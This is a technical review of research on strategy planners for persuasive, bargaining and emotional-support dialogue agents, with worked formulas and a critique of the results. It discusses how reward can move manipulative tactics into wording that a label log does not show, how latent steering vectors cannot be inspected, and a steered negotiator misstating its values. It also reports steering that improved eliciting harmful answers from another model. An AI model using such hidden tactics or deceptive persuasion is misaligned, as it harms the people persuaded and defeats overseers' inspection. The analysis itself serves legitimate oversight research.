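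The frozen model also names the user's emotion after each message, and the prompt for the next proposals includes the list of emotions so far. Without this emotion tracking, the buyer's share fell from 0.439 to 0.316 in runs with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With the same model, DialogXpert reached 98.8% success in emotional support, 99.5% in tutoring and deals in 97.5% of negotiations, taking two or three turns on average. The researchers count 4 language-model calls per turn for DialogXpert, against about 30 for DPDP, a planner that simulates possible continuations before it chooses.

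These high scores call for some caution. Bin Abdur Rakib and colleagues took the rival planners' results from earlier papers, and their tables list PPDPP's GPT-3.5 figures under Vicuna. In DialogXpert, one model plays the agent, the user and the reward model, so replacing it changes all three. A more agreeable simulated user would improve the score just as a better planner would. Bin Abdur Rakib and colleagues also acknowledge in their 2025 preprint that the reward model sometimes ended emotional-support conversations too early, which makes an agent look both faster and more successful.

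The learned ranking helps more in some tasks than in others. Without it, the agent still succeeded in 94.0% of emotional-support cases, but its share in bargaining fell from 0.439 to 0.295. The best results came from a setting in which the agent ignored the ranking half the time and tried a random act, which suggests that the choice among the four proposals mattered little at some turns. Probably most of the proposals were acceptable, or the simulated users were easy to satisfy.

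In the fairest comparison, which was small, four annotators read replies from DialogXpert and PPDPP in 20 emotional-support conversations, with Vicuna generating the replies for both. They preferred DialogXpert in 51% of overall judgements and PPDPP in 41%. The two were nearly level on the quality of suggestions, at 48% and 46%.

### Learning from recorded conversations

*DiPS* (July 2026) trains an agent to persuade residents to leave during a wildfire. Because the agent can't practise in real fires, it learned from recordings of an earlier study, in which people played the emergency operator and experimenters played residents by choosing from recorded lines. The planner chooses among five persuasion policies rather than single acts such as "reassure". Each policy consists of a written description of an approach and a store of example replies, and is named after the resident whose conversations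 supplied the examples (Bob, Niki, Lindsay, Ross or Michelle). The reward is 1 at the end of a conversation in which the resident agrees to leave, and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary Q-learning works badly on recordings because the target y takes the maximum over all acts, including ones that no operator tried in that situation. The network may greatly overestimate such an act's value, and no new conversation will correct the error. The researchers used implicit Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with an estimate V(s′) based only on choices in the recordings. Training penalises underestimates more than overestimates to bring V close to the value of the best of those choices. Suppose three recorded choices turned out to be worth 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.33, but if underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the best-fitting V is about 0.82.

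In a talk on *DiPS*, the researchers gave the example of a resident named Mary who refuses to leave without her husband. The planner scores Lindsay's policy at 2.44, Ross's at 2.20 and the others below 2. It picks Lindsay's, which is described as acknowledging the worry first and then offering concrete help. The language model then writes that a unit is on its way to find the husband. Since no conversation can earn a reward above 1, the scores are useful only for ranking the policies.

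The recordings also limit what the planner can learn because, as the researchers describe the data, each conversation uses only the policy learned for that resident. The planner therefore gets no examples of Bob's policy failing with Lindsay, or of an operator switching approach halfway through. It may mainly be learning which of the five residents the current one sounds like.

DiPS came last in the first simulation, with a 63% success rate against 81% for plain prompting and 78% for a third agent, which received example replies from one common pool. The researchers then paid people to play the residents, and each person talked to all three agents. Averaged over the characters, the success rates were 79% for DiPS, 74% for plain prompting and 68% for the common pool. DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations, plain prompting in 42 and the common pool in 35, so the two-conversation lead of DiPS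 over plain prompting could easily be chance.

After this, the researchers rewrote the simulated residents so that each had a specific obstacle. Ross, for example, now needed a definite transport plan before he would go. In the new simulation, DiPS succeeded 92% of the time, plain prompting 88%, and a random choice among the five policies 78%. The researchers concluded that the first simulation had been unrealistic, and the human results suggest the same. But they also improved the agent's prompts in the same revision, so either change could explain the higher score.

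Human operators still did better, persuading 89% of residents across the four characters that both studies covered, compared with 72% for the three AI agents combined. The largest gap was with Ross, who is stranded with passengers who can't walk. Human operators persuaded him 27 times out of 29, and the agents 9 times out of 18. One human operator promised him a van, while one agent told him that no vehicle was available and that he had to get out on his own, a problem that a better choice among persuasion policies would not fix.

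### Training the strategy and the sentence together

PPDPP, TRIP and DialogXpert treat two messages with the same label as the same action, although one may work much better than the other. For this reason, *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen et al., September 2026) does not use a frozen generator. Its agent is a single model, Qwen3-14B, that writes a strategy label and then a sentence to fit it, and training changes both.

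The planner practices with a more elaborate simulated user, which has a record of beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. A language model proposes how each of the agent's messages should change this record, and fixed rules limit the change. If the user accepts a message because of its arguments, a belief can move by at most 1 point on a scale from 0 to 4, and an intention by 0.8. If the user accepts it because of a superficial cue, such as an air of trustworthiness, the limits are 0.3 for a belief and 0.6 for an intention. An agent can therefore get a commitment from this user without changing its beliefs much, and the reward for a donation counts the commitment.

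The stored record lets the researchers return to the same moment and try alternatives. At selected turns they run two strategies with two wordings each. They then split the credit for a message in two:

Q(x, k, u) − V(x) = [U(x, k) − V(x)] + [Q(x, k, u) − U(x, k)]

V is the expected result in situation x, U is the expected result once the agent has chosen strategy k, and Q is the expected result once it has also chosen sentence u. Suppose V is 0.45, U is 0.55 for an emotional appeal, and Q is 0.40 for the sentence that expresses it. The strategy is credited with U − V = +0.10 and the sentence with Q − U = −0.15, so training makes the strategy more likely and the sentence less likely. When the researchers replaced the separate estimates with a shared one, the trained agent did worse on all three tasks than it had before reinforcement learning.

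A strategy log can still record the label, but reward can now change the tactics in the wording without changing the label. The same is true of other systems that train the generator.

Ma and colleagues tested their agent on 100 cases per task, and ran older planners with GPT-5.5 as the writer. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Writer | Emotional support | Donations | Bargaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
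| Plain prompting | GPT-5.5 | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| PPDPP | GPT-5.5 | 0.585 | 0.430 | 0.489 |
| DialogXpert | GPT-5.5 | 0.603 | 0.450 | 0.473 |
| Plain prompting | Qwen3-14B | 0.539 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-14B | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Strategy and wording trained together | Qwen3-14B | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |

Training brought a small model level with the much larger GPT-5.5, and its leads are tiny. On donations, it scored 0.460 against GPT-5.5's 0.450, a difference of one conversation. Five annotators compared conversations without knowing which agent had produced them. They found the trained agent more persuasive about donations than PPDPP with GPT-5.5, and better at identifying a person's distress and comforting them. They saw no clear difference between the two in bargaining.

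With GPT-5.5 as the writer, PPDPP was no better than plain prompting in two of the three tasks. In bargaining, where it had roughly doubled the buyer's share in 2023, it was ahead by only 0.005. The tests differ in their simulated users and scoring, so they don't prove that newer models have made the planner redundant. Results on charity persuasion, which Deng and colleagues did not test, are just as unstable. PPDPP led plain prompting by 32.3% to 9.3% in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, but trailed by 46.3% to 46.8% in the figures that Bin Abdur Rakib and colleagues list and by 43% to 45% in Ma and colleagues' test. For a developer with a current model, control over tactics is probably a better reason to add such a planner than a higher success rate.

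## Choosing the next move by looking ahead

PPDPP's planner favours acts that worked in practice conversations, but it doesn't predict how this particular user might answer. A planner can also look ahead, as a chess program does. Before each message, it simulates how the conversation might continue after different acts and picks the act with the best prospects. It can work without training, but each reply takes longer, and a poor simulation of the user leads to poor choices.

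Most planners of this kind use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many continuations and keeps statistics on each candidate move. MCTS has worked very well in the board game Go, where the rules determine the board after each move. A dialogue planner has to predict what a person will say next, so earlier researchers trained separate networks to imitate users and estimate success. In 2023, Yu and colleagues built GDP-Zero, a planner that replaced all of these networks with prompts to one language model, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5). They had first tried to train a planner on PersuasionForGood, but at best it matched the human persuader's next act 18–25% of the time.

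### One simulation

Suppose a user has just said that they have never heard of Save the Children. GDP-Zero now runs a fixed number of simulations, each with four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the current conversation, the planner follows the most promising act at each turn until it reaches a sequence of acts that it has not tried. For each act along the way, the language model writes the persuader's message and then, in the opposite role, the user's reply.
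2. Expansion: the model names a suitable next act 15 times. The planner adds one to each act's count and turns the counts into probabilities. With seven acts, one that the model named eight times gets 9/22, or 41%, and one that it never named still gets 1/22, or about 5%.
3. Evaluation: the planner adds a question about donating, and the model answers it ten times as the user. A donation counts as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1. Two donations, four positive reactions, three neutral ones and one negative one would average 0.35.
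4. Backpropagation: the planner uses this value to update the statistics of every act on the path.

During selection, the planner follows the act with the highest score

U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average value of act a so far in situation s, N is the number of times the planner has tried it, P is its probability from the expansion stage, and c sets how much the planner explores. The sum runs over all acts. The first term favours acts that have done well, and the second favours acts with few tries. Yu and colleagues print the formula without P, but their algorithm computes and stores it, and their released code, *GDP-Zero*, multiplies by it. (The code also contains a small action mask, which rules out everything but a greeting on the first turn.)

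Take c = 1 and leave P out for the moment. Say the planner has tried act A six times, with an average value of 0.55, and act B three times, with an average of 0.60. That makes nine tries, and the square root of nine is 3:

- Act A scores 0.55 + 3/7, or about 0.98.
- Act B scores 0.60 + 3/4, or 1.35.

The planner follows B. If this simulation returns a value of only 0.2, B's count rises to four and its average falls to 0.60 + (0.2 − 0.60)/4 = 0.50. B now has a lower average than A, but the planner will try it once more because B has had fewer tries, which keeps its score higher (1.13 against 1.00). Including P can change the choice. If the model had given A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, A would have had the higher score in the original comparison, 0.85 to 0.825.

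After the last simulation, the planner chooses the act it has tried most often, since a high average from one or two tries may be luck. It then sends the message with the highest estimated value among those the model has already written for that act, instead of generating a new one. Yu and colleagues call this step response selection. The search therefore influences the wording as well as the act. If one draft of an emotion appeal describes children in a war zone and another makes the user feel guilty, GDP-Zero sends whichever did better with the simulated user, and the strategy log has the same label for both.

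### Storing acts instead of sentences

In a standard "closed-loop" tree, each point stands for one specific conversation. If the model writes an odd reply for the simulated user, every later simulation on that branch builds on it. GDP-Zero's "open-loop" tree identifies a point only by the acts that led there, such as a credibility appeal followed by an emotion appeal. Each time a simulation passes through the point, the model writes new messages, until k versions are stored. After that, the planner picks one of the k at random. Yu and colleagues mostly set k to 3. An act's average value then reflects several ways the exchange might go, so one odd reply distorts it less.

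The drawback is that the planner averages over different simulated replies when it estimates the value of the next act, even though those replies may call for different follow-ups. For example, one simulated user might ask where the money goes, and another might complain of having none. The harm is limited because GDP-Zero starts a new search after the real user answers.

Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the planner's messages with those of the original human persuaders. ChatGPT chose the open-loop planner's messages over the humans' 91.1% of the time, the closed-loop planner's 88.1% and messages written without planning 87.2%, so most of the small gain from planning came from regenerating the text. Removing response selection barely changed the open-loop planner's rate (91.0%), but with Codex, an older model, it lowered the rate from 45.5% to 40.8%.

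### ChatGPT as the judge

The main test used 154 turns from 20 recorded conversations. For each turn, ChatGPT wrote one message with GDP-Zero and one without, and then judged which was more persuasive:

| Simulations | Starting value of an untried act | Time per message | Preference for GDP-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 18 seconds | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 36 seconds | 50.9% |
| 20 | 0 | 75 seconds | 53.2% |
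| 50 | 0 | 740 seconds | 59.3% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 36 seconds | 57.8% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 36 seconds | 53.0% |

With 10 simulations and a starting value of 0, planning was no better than a coin toss, possibly because the selection formula makes the planner slow to try other acts. Suppose the first act has a probability of 0.5 and keeps averaging a value of 0.5, and the runner-up has a probability of 0.2. If untried acts start at 0, the planner simulates the first act 11 times before it tries the runner-up. If they start at 0.25, it tries the runner-up after five. This may explain the jump to 57.8% with a starting value of 0.25, though the lower result with a starting value of 0.5 suggests that chance also played a part.

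ChatGPT, the judge, had clear flaws. When both messages were identical, it chose the first one 95% of the time, so the researchers randomised the order. It also tended to prefer longer messages. GDP-Zero won 71% of comparisons when the user had just reacted negatively and 59% when the reaction was positive, so looking ahead seemed to help most with reluctant people.

### Ratings from people

Yu and colleagues also had online workers each talk to one of three chatbots. The first used GDP-Zero with 10 simulations. The second used the act ChatGPT named most often, without any search. The third followed the rules of RAP, an earlier system.

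*Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced RAP, whose planner works through an agenda of 11 acts rather than looking ahead. The acts run from a greeting and questions to appeals, a donation request and a goodbye, and their order follows the most common act at each turn in human conversations. Before each act, the original RAP responds to the user by retrieving a stored answer to a factual question or having a social chatbot reply to a comment. A second language model then adds a message that carries out the act. People rated this system as friendlier and more competent than the second language model alone, and wrote 5.75 words per turn to it, compared with 3.70 to that model. But the agenda includes a promise by the chatbot to donate its own money and a story about an acquaintance, acts that Yu and colleagues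 later dropped as unsuitable for a chatbot.

In the 2023 study, ChatGPT wrote the text for all three chatbots, and each had a separate step for choosing an act. The comparison therefore tests search, not the separation of planning from wording. All ratings except the first are on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | GDP-Zero (40 people) | No search (35 people) | RAP's rules (36 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
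| Probability of donating (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Increased intention to donate | 4.30 | 3.77 | 4.08 |
| Convincing | 4.38 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Natural | 4.38 | 4.03 | 4.25 |
| Manipulative | 2.29 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

People found the chatbot with search more convincing and less manipulative than the others. One plausible reason is that it asked for a donation less often than the version without search in the first five turns, and more often later. It also balanced emotional and logical appeals, while the version without search relied more on emotional ones.

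However, the evidence for the difference in perceived manipulation is fairly weak. Yu and colleagues mark it as significant at the 1% level, but a two-sided t-test on their reported averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.04 against the version without search and 0.26 against RAP. The 95% confidence interval for the first comparison runs from almost zero to about 1.3 points. Of the 216 people who began the survey, 74 did not finish and the researchers excluded another 31, which could distort the ratings if people who disliked one of the chatbots were more likely to quit.

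The survey suggests that looking ahead did not make the chatbot seem pushier to these workers, who knew they were talking to a machine about a small donation. But even a much larger survey of this kind would only measure whether people felt manipulated. Someone who believes a false claim has no reason to give a high rating, so the average could be low whether the persuasion was honest or the manipulation was well hidden. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check the messages for false claims and pressure.

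### Searching only when the planner is unsure

A 36-second wait is hard to justify when the right move is obvious, so *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combines search with a small trained planner like PPDPP's. Its system, DPDP, checks the gap between the probabilities of the small planner's two most likely acts. If the planner assigns 0.70 to a question and 0.15 to reassurance, the gap is 0.55 and DPDP asks the question. If the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.33, the gap is only 0.03, so DPDP runs a search. Developers choose roughly what share of turns should get a search, and DPDP uses earlier gaps to adjust the threshold below which it searches.

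The small planner first learns from human conversations in which GPT-3.5 has scored every turn, so that it favours good choices over bad ones. It then learns from practice conversations in which the search picks the acts. The planner also supplies the probabilities P for the search. In tutoring, when DPDP searched at every turn, it succeeded in 97.3% of exercises with the trained planner's probabilities, compared with 75.2% with GPT-3.5's guesses and 77.0% with equal probabilities for all acts. In emotional support, all three versions succeeded about 98–99% of the time. The researchers' explanation for the difference is that several acts may suit a distressed person, while a student's mistake often calls for a particular one.

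In bargaining, more search brought more deals on worse terms:

| Turns with search | Deals | Buyer's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.5% | 0.411 |
| 22% | 83.0% | 0.310 |
| 51% | 94.7% | 0.312 |
| 60% | 96.8% | 0.286 |
| All | 97.3% | 0.273 |

In completed deals, the buyer's share was about 0.55 without search and 0.28 with search at every turn. For the television, those shares correspond to prices of about $229 and $252, respectively. He et al. suggest that the search stops as soon as the benefit passes a set threshold, whereas the small planner learned from the more profitable conversations that the search found.

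In emotional support, search at every turn raised the success rate from 90.0% to 99.2% and cut the average conversation to 2.1 turns. The researchers find this unrealistic, since a person's problem is unlikely to be solved in two exchanges, and attribute it to a reward model that misjudged the patient's state. Search can make such errors worse because it favors whatever the reward model scores highly, and the same model then grades the result. Human annotators preferred DPDP to PPDPP in emotional support, but they saw only conversations from the small planner without search.

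He et al. also report that too much search lowers the success rate in tutoring, which they attribute to "overthinking". The rate was 98.2% with search on half the turns and 97.3% with search on every turn, a difference of one exercise out of 113.

### Rehearsing whole conversations

The planner in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, does not build a tree. NRPA-GD (nested rollout policy adaptation for goal-oriented dialogue) simulates conversations to the end and shifts its preferences towards the acts in the best one. Each act b has a weight w_b, and the planner picks it with probability

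P(b) = e^(w_b) / Σ_d e^(w_d)

where the sum runs over all acts. After each simulated conversation, the planner goes through the best sequence of acts so far. For each act a in that sequence, it lowers every weight w_b by αP(b) and then raises w_a by α, where α is the step size. Suppose there are five equally likely acts and α is 1. The weight of the act in the best sequence rises by 0.8 and the others fall by 0.2, which takes that act's probability from 20% to about 40%.

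As the method is described, an act's weight doesn't change from turn to turn. The weights can favour hints over corrections, but they can't encode that a hint should come first, because only the stored best sequence records the order of acts.

A level-1 search consists of up to ten conversations. A level-2 search has up to ten rounds, each a full level-1 search, for a maximum of 100 conversations. A search stops early if several rounds bring no improvement. On PersuasionForGood, with GPT-4o-mini writing and GPT-3.5 judging, messages from level 1 beat ChatGPT's in 68.6% of comparisons and those from level 2 in 77.5%. GDP-Zero with 50 simulations won 58.7%.

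In simulated emotional support, tutoring and bargaining, NRPA-GD succeeded every time with GPT-3.5. With Qwen3-0.6B, a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, it succeeded in every tutoring exercise and at least 98.9% of negotiations, but could not complete emotional-support conversations within the turn limit. NRPA-GD's developers conclude that a tiny model with planning can surpass ChatGPT.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because NRPA-GD has one language model simulate both sides, so the tiny buyer model probably faced an equally tiny seller model. In tutoring with GPT-3.5, level 2 needed 1.03 turns on average, so the simulated student almost always produced the right translation after the tutor's first message and hardly tested the planner. More generally, if the same model plays the user in both the search and the test, the planner has already practiced on the user it is tested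 with. The study's human annotators compared only level 1 with level 2, and preferred level 2 overall.

### What a reply costs

| Planner | Work before a reply | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPDP, small planner only | No search | 3 model calls |
| DPDP, search | 10 simulations | Up to 30 model calls |
| GDP-Zero | 10 simulations | 36 seconds |
| GDP-Zero | 50 simulations | 740 seconds, or 636 in the NRPA-GD study |
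| NRPA-GD, level 1 | Up to 10 conversations | 239 seconds |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | Up to 100 conversations | 1,039 seconds |

The small planner needs fewer calls in real use than the first row shows. Two of its three calls simulate the user and score the conversation, and with a real user the agent needs only the call that writes the message. A search needs all three for every simulation. GDP-Zero needs at least four, because it also uses the language model to get the probabilities that DPDP gets from its small planner.

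These times depend on the models and connections used. Faster models shorten them but don't reduce the number of calls, and every call costs money. NRPA-GD's level 1 was both faster and better than GDP-Zero with 50 simulations, but it still took four minutes, which is far too long for a chat. Level 2 took over 17 minutes.

### Searching in advance

Developers can avoid the wait by running the search before anyone uses the agent and training a model on the results. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) started with 100 emotional-support conversations and used MCTS to explore other strategies at each turn. Language models played the distressed person and the supporter, ranked eight strategies, and scored the replies for empathy, information, human-likeness and choice of strategy.

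The researchers kept complete conversations in which every reply scored above a threshold, and paired those replies with low-scoring alternatives from the same turn. This produced 423 conversations with 14,383 messages, 8,157 of them rejected alternatives. They then trained models by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π_θ(l)/π_ref(l)])

Here w is the preferred strategy and reply, and l is the rejected pair. π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under the original model. β is a scaling factor, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.63. The model thus learns which strategies to avoid at a given moment as well as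 which to use.

After ordinary training on good replies, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 31.3 out of 100 for choosing the same strategy as the reference. It scored 34.5 after training on pairs. Ordinary training also made the model overuse some strategies, raising its bias score from 1.18 to 2.65, while the model trained on pairs scored 1.11. Human evaluators found the replies of the model trained on pairs more satisfying in 62% of comparisons and less satisfying in 19%.

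To check whether the search was needed, Zhao and colleagues replaced its rejected replies with ones that used random strategies. The strategy score fell to 31.8 with Llama and from 35.8 to 29.9 with Gemma 2 9B, so the search was useful for those two models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score barely changed (23.2 to 22.9).

The trained models run at normal speed, but they are no longer frozen, and their training examples contain sentences as well as strategies.

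### When the other side plans too

The simulated users described so far react to the agent but do not plan against it. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treats a conversation as a game between two language models that both choose their moves strategically. Each move is an instruction, such as to write in an assertive tone, and another language model scores the outcome for each side. A solver then looks for an equilibrium, in which each side has a probability for every move and neither can do better by changing only its own probabilities.

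One such solver is counterfactual regret minimisation. At each decision point, it calculates how much more a player would have earned with a different move. If an assertive message earned 2 and a submissive one would have earned 5, the regret for not being submissive grows by 3. The solver then chooses moves with high accumulated regret more often, and over many rounds the average behaviour approaches an equilibrium.

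Gemp and colleagues tested the idea without human participants, on 200 generated games in which models scheduled meetings, traded fruit or debated. They calculated what a player would gain by following the solver while the other side continued without guidance. The gain was 0.106 in debate, where an argument scores 0 or 1, and just under 0.04 in the other two games.

In fruit trading, the solver could choose a "calm", "assertive", "submissive" or "any" tone, and at first it gave "submissive" the highest probability. The researchers suggest that a submissive tone may exploit the other model by appealing to a sense of responsibility or fairness. If so, readers can't tell from the label how the message gets its result.

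Solving these games takes even more computation than searching for one side's best move. Four tones and two messages from each player give 4⁴, or 256, possible sequences of tones, and the model may need to write several versions of each message. To avoid repeating this work, Gemp and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the solver's choices. In new fruit-trading games, a player who could pick either the network's guidance or none would choose the network about 76% of the time at equilibrium. In meeting-scheduling games, where the moves are days of the week, the player would choose it only 44% of the time.

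They also used a solver that can add moves. It generates random new instructions, tries them against the current equilibrium and keeps the one with the highest payoff. In fruit trading, it added "angry", then "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". A developer who had approved only the original four tones would have to review each addition, because the planner could otherwise choose an unapproved one.

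## What the planner sends to the language model: labels, vectors or written advice

After choosing a move, a planner has to pass it to the language model that writes the message. Most of the planners described so far send a label, which a lookup table turns into a sentence of instructions. Others send either a list of numbers that acts directly on the model's internals or advice written by a second language model. The format limits what the planner can specify and what a reader can learn from the strategy log.

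### Labels and stock instructions

Deng and colleagues' PPDPP uses a lookup table with 11 entries for bargaining. If the planner picks "Disagree with a proposal", the system adds the sentence "Please disagree with the proposed price." to GPT-3.5's prompt. The sentence is the same for every item, price and person, so the language model has to choose the grounds for the objection.

A choice among 11 labels carries at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of information, and a choice among the eight emotional-support labels carries at most 3. One of those eight is "Others", whose instruction is only that the therapist chats with the patient.

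Because the vocabulary is small, an inspector can read the whole table in a few minutes and know every instruction the planner could send. Labels are also easy to count, so a sudden rise in one of them across thousands of conversations would stand out. The instructions are ordinary text, so this channel works with closed commercial models.

### Two tokens that are not words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, replaced the label with a vector, or list of numbers. Their method, DAT, relies on a language model's first step, which is to split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and convert each token into a vector. Researchers with access to the model's internals can therefore insert vectors that don't correspond to any word.

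At each turn:

1. The frozen model processes the conversation so far. The vector it computes for the last token, in its last layer, serves as a summary.
2. The planner, a small neural network, turns the summary into 64 numbers. These are the action.
3. A fixed matrix expands the 64 numbers into two vectors, each the size of a token.
4. The two vectors go in front of the conversation, and the model writes its message as usual.

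In symbols, the message q is drawn from

q ~ f( · | π(g(e)) W ‖ e )

where e is the conversation as a sequence of vectors, g(e) is the summary, π is the planner and W is the matrix. The sign ‖ means that one sequence is placed before the other, and f is the frozen model.

An untrained planner would put two meaningless vectors in front of the conversation and spoil the model's output, so training begins with "self-cloning". The model first holds conversations without steering. Li and colleagues then train the planner and the matrix together to make those same messages as likely as possible with the two vectors in place. This lets reinforcement learning start from a model that still writes normally, although self-cloning itself brings no improvement.

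For the second stage, the researchers freeze the matrix and collect 10,000 short conversations, adding random noise to the 64 numbers each time. A second network, the critic, learns the values Q(s, a), as DialogXpert's small network does. The planner's weights φ then move in the direction

E[ ∇_a Q(s, a) ∇_φ π(s) ]

The first factor shows whether raising or lowering each of the 64 numbers should increase the reward. A planner that uses labels has no such guidance, because there are no intermediate values between labels such as "greeting" and "counter-offer". Once the conversations were collected, this stage took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

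Li and colleagues tested DAT on Sotopia, a set of 450 simulated social situations that include negotiation, persuasion and collaboration. GPT-4 scores each agent on seven dimensions, including whether it reaches its goal, keeps its secrets and follows social rules.

| Agent | Score with Llama-2-7B as partner | Score with Llama-3-8B as partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, no steering | 3.24 ± 0.14 | 3.25 ± 0.14 |
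| Llama-2-7B after self-cloning | 3.24 ± 0.15 | 3.29 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning | 3.59 ± 0.13 | 3.73 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 3.53 ± 0.14 | 3.65 ± 0.12 |

The test can't confirm the researchers' conclusion that the steered model surpasses GPT-4, because the scores of 3.59 and 3.53 are well within each other's margins, which are only 68% intervals. The improvement over the unsteered model is more convincing. If the margins are treated as standard errors, the gain of 0.48 with the Llama-3 partner is significant at the 5% level, and the gain of 0.35 with the Llama-2 partner is just short of it.

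Li and colleagues also found that steering made a model better at drawing harmful answers out of another model over several turns.

Li and colleagues print one Sotopia conversation with and without steering. Two roommates, Isabella and Donovan, are dividing three books, two hats and a ball. Without steering, Donovan is dismissive and calls the items "just stuff". With steering, he discusses what each item is worth, which the researchers describe as more thoughtful and open. However, his first steered message values a book at 4 points and the ball at 3, the reverse of the values in his private instructions. He gives the true values two messages later. A small model could easily have mixed up the two numbers, but a negotiator who wanted the books could also have misstated their value on purpose. The 64 numbers used to steer the message don't show which happened, because nobody knows what any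 of them means. The researchers leave interpreting the vectors to future work, and suggest sorting them into categories or translating them into words.

In *Latent-IM* (2026), a small controller uses the internal activity of a frozen speech model to choose the next conversational action, and the system carries out that action by steering the model's activity. It chose actions better than systems that had only the transcript. If the actions have names, a log could record the name of the chosen action, even though the steering itself consists of numbers.

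### Policies discovered in transcripts

Someone has to write the list of strategy labels, and it may be incomplete. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner called LDPP (latent dialogue policy planning), which finds policies in transcripts without strategy labels. "Latent" means that the policies are inferred from the data, so they have no names.

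LDPP's main version has a "codebook" of 24 vectors. During training, a network called the encoder takes one message by the supporter or persuader and gives each codebook vector Z_k a weight p_k. The weights add up to 1, and the policy z is the weighted average

z = Σ_k p_k Z_k

A frozen language model then tries to reproduce the message from z and the preceding conversation. The conversation already reveals the topic, so z helps most if it captures what the speaker was trying to do. Training adjusts the encoder and codebook to make the reproduction more accurate.

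Averaging the vectors lets a small codebook express many policies. If one vector tends to go with sympathy and another with advice, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produce a policy between the two. In one comparison, a codebook of six vectors did slightly better than one of 24.

The language model can't use z directly, so LDPP uses a small adapter network called P-Former to convert z into a few token-sized vectors, which replace the written strategy in the prompt. He and colleagues tested between two and 24 vectors and got the best results with two. They suggest that more vectors add noise. Li and colleagues had also settled on two because more could harm the language.

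The planner has to choose a policy before the message exists. It learns to predict the encoder's weights from the earlier conversation, using only turns that earned a high enough reward. Reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations follows, with implicit Q-learning, the method used in *DiPS*. For the adapter, each recorded message counts in proportion to

e^(Q(h, z) − V(h))

where h is the conversation so far, Q is the expected result after policy z, and V is the expected result before choosing one. A policy that is 0.5 better than expected gives its message a weight of 1.65, and one that is 0.5 worse gives it 0.61. Reward therefore trains the adapter as well as the planner. The same policy vector may produce different text after this stage than before it, even though the language model hasn't changed, so an inspector who had worked out what a vector does would have to check again.

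He and colleagues tested LDPP mainly with Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model, writing the messages. They trained the emotional-support planner on ExTES, a collection of 11,117 conversations, and then used it on ESConv without further training. These are the success rates in simulated conversations:

| Agent | ExTES | ESConv | Donations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompting | 61.3% | 62.3% | 63.0% |
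| PPDPP | 55.8% | 51.5% | 74.5% |
| LDPP without reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 53.8% | 57.0% |
| LDPP | 90.3% | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompting | 81.0% | 76.2% | 46.0% |

The discovered policies were of little use before reinforcement learning. Without that stage, LDPP did about as well as plain prompting on ExTES and worse on the other two tests. The stage trains both the planner and the adapter, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from better choices and how much from better wording. ChatGPT also judged whether each conversation succeeded, and the researchers had used it to expand the donation data from 817 conversations to 5,579.

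Three annotators compared 50 conversations per task. In emotional support, they preferred LDPP to PPDPP by 68% to 10%. Against the same small model fine-tuned on the transcripts, LDPP won on the quality of suggestions (32% to 10%) but lost on identifying the person's problem (6% to 32%). He et al. noticed that LDPP rarely asked for details and started giving advice soon after the person had described the problem. A log of PPDPP's labels would show this habit as too few "Question" labels and too many "Providing Suggestions" labels, but to spot it in a log of LDPP's codebook weights, someone would first have to find out which vectors correspond to questions.

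The researchers started on this by collecting the messages closest to each of the most-used vectors. Messages in the same group had similar meanings. One group consists of greetings, and another of requests for an example of a recent argument or misunderstanding. But several groups offer sympathy in much the same words, and it is hard to tell from the examples why they are separate. Mixed policies would be even harder to name. He and colleagues list better explanations of the policies as future work.

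### Strategies written by a second language model

A planner that writes in plain language needs no action set or codebook. *EPO* (explicit policy optimisation; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains Llama-3-8B to write a strategy before each message, and a frozen model such as GPT-4o writes the message. The planner sees the speaker's goal, the conversation and its own earlier strategies. Its prompt limits each strategy to a phrase or sentence of at most ten words. The frozen model can override a strategy that seems poor, so the log contains suggested strategies that the messages may not have followed.

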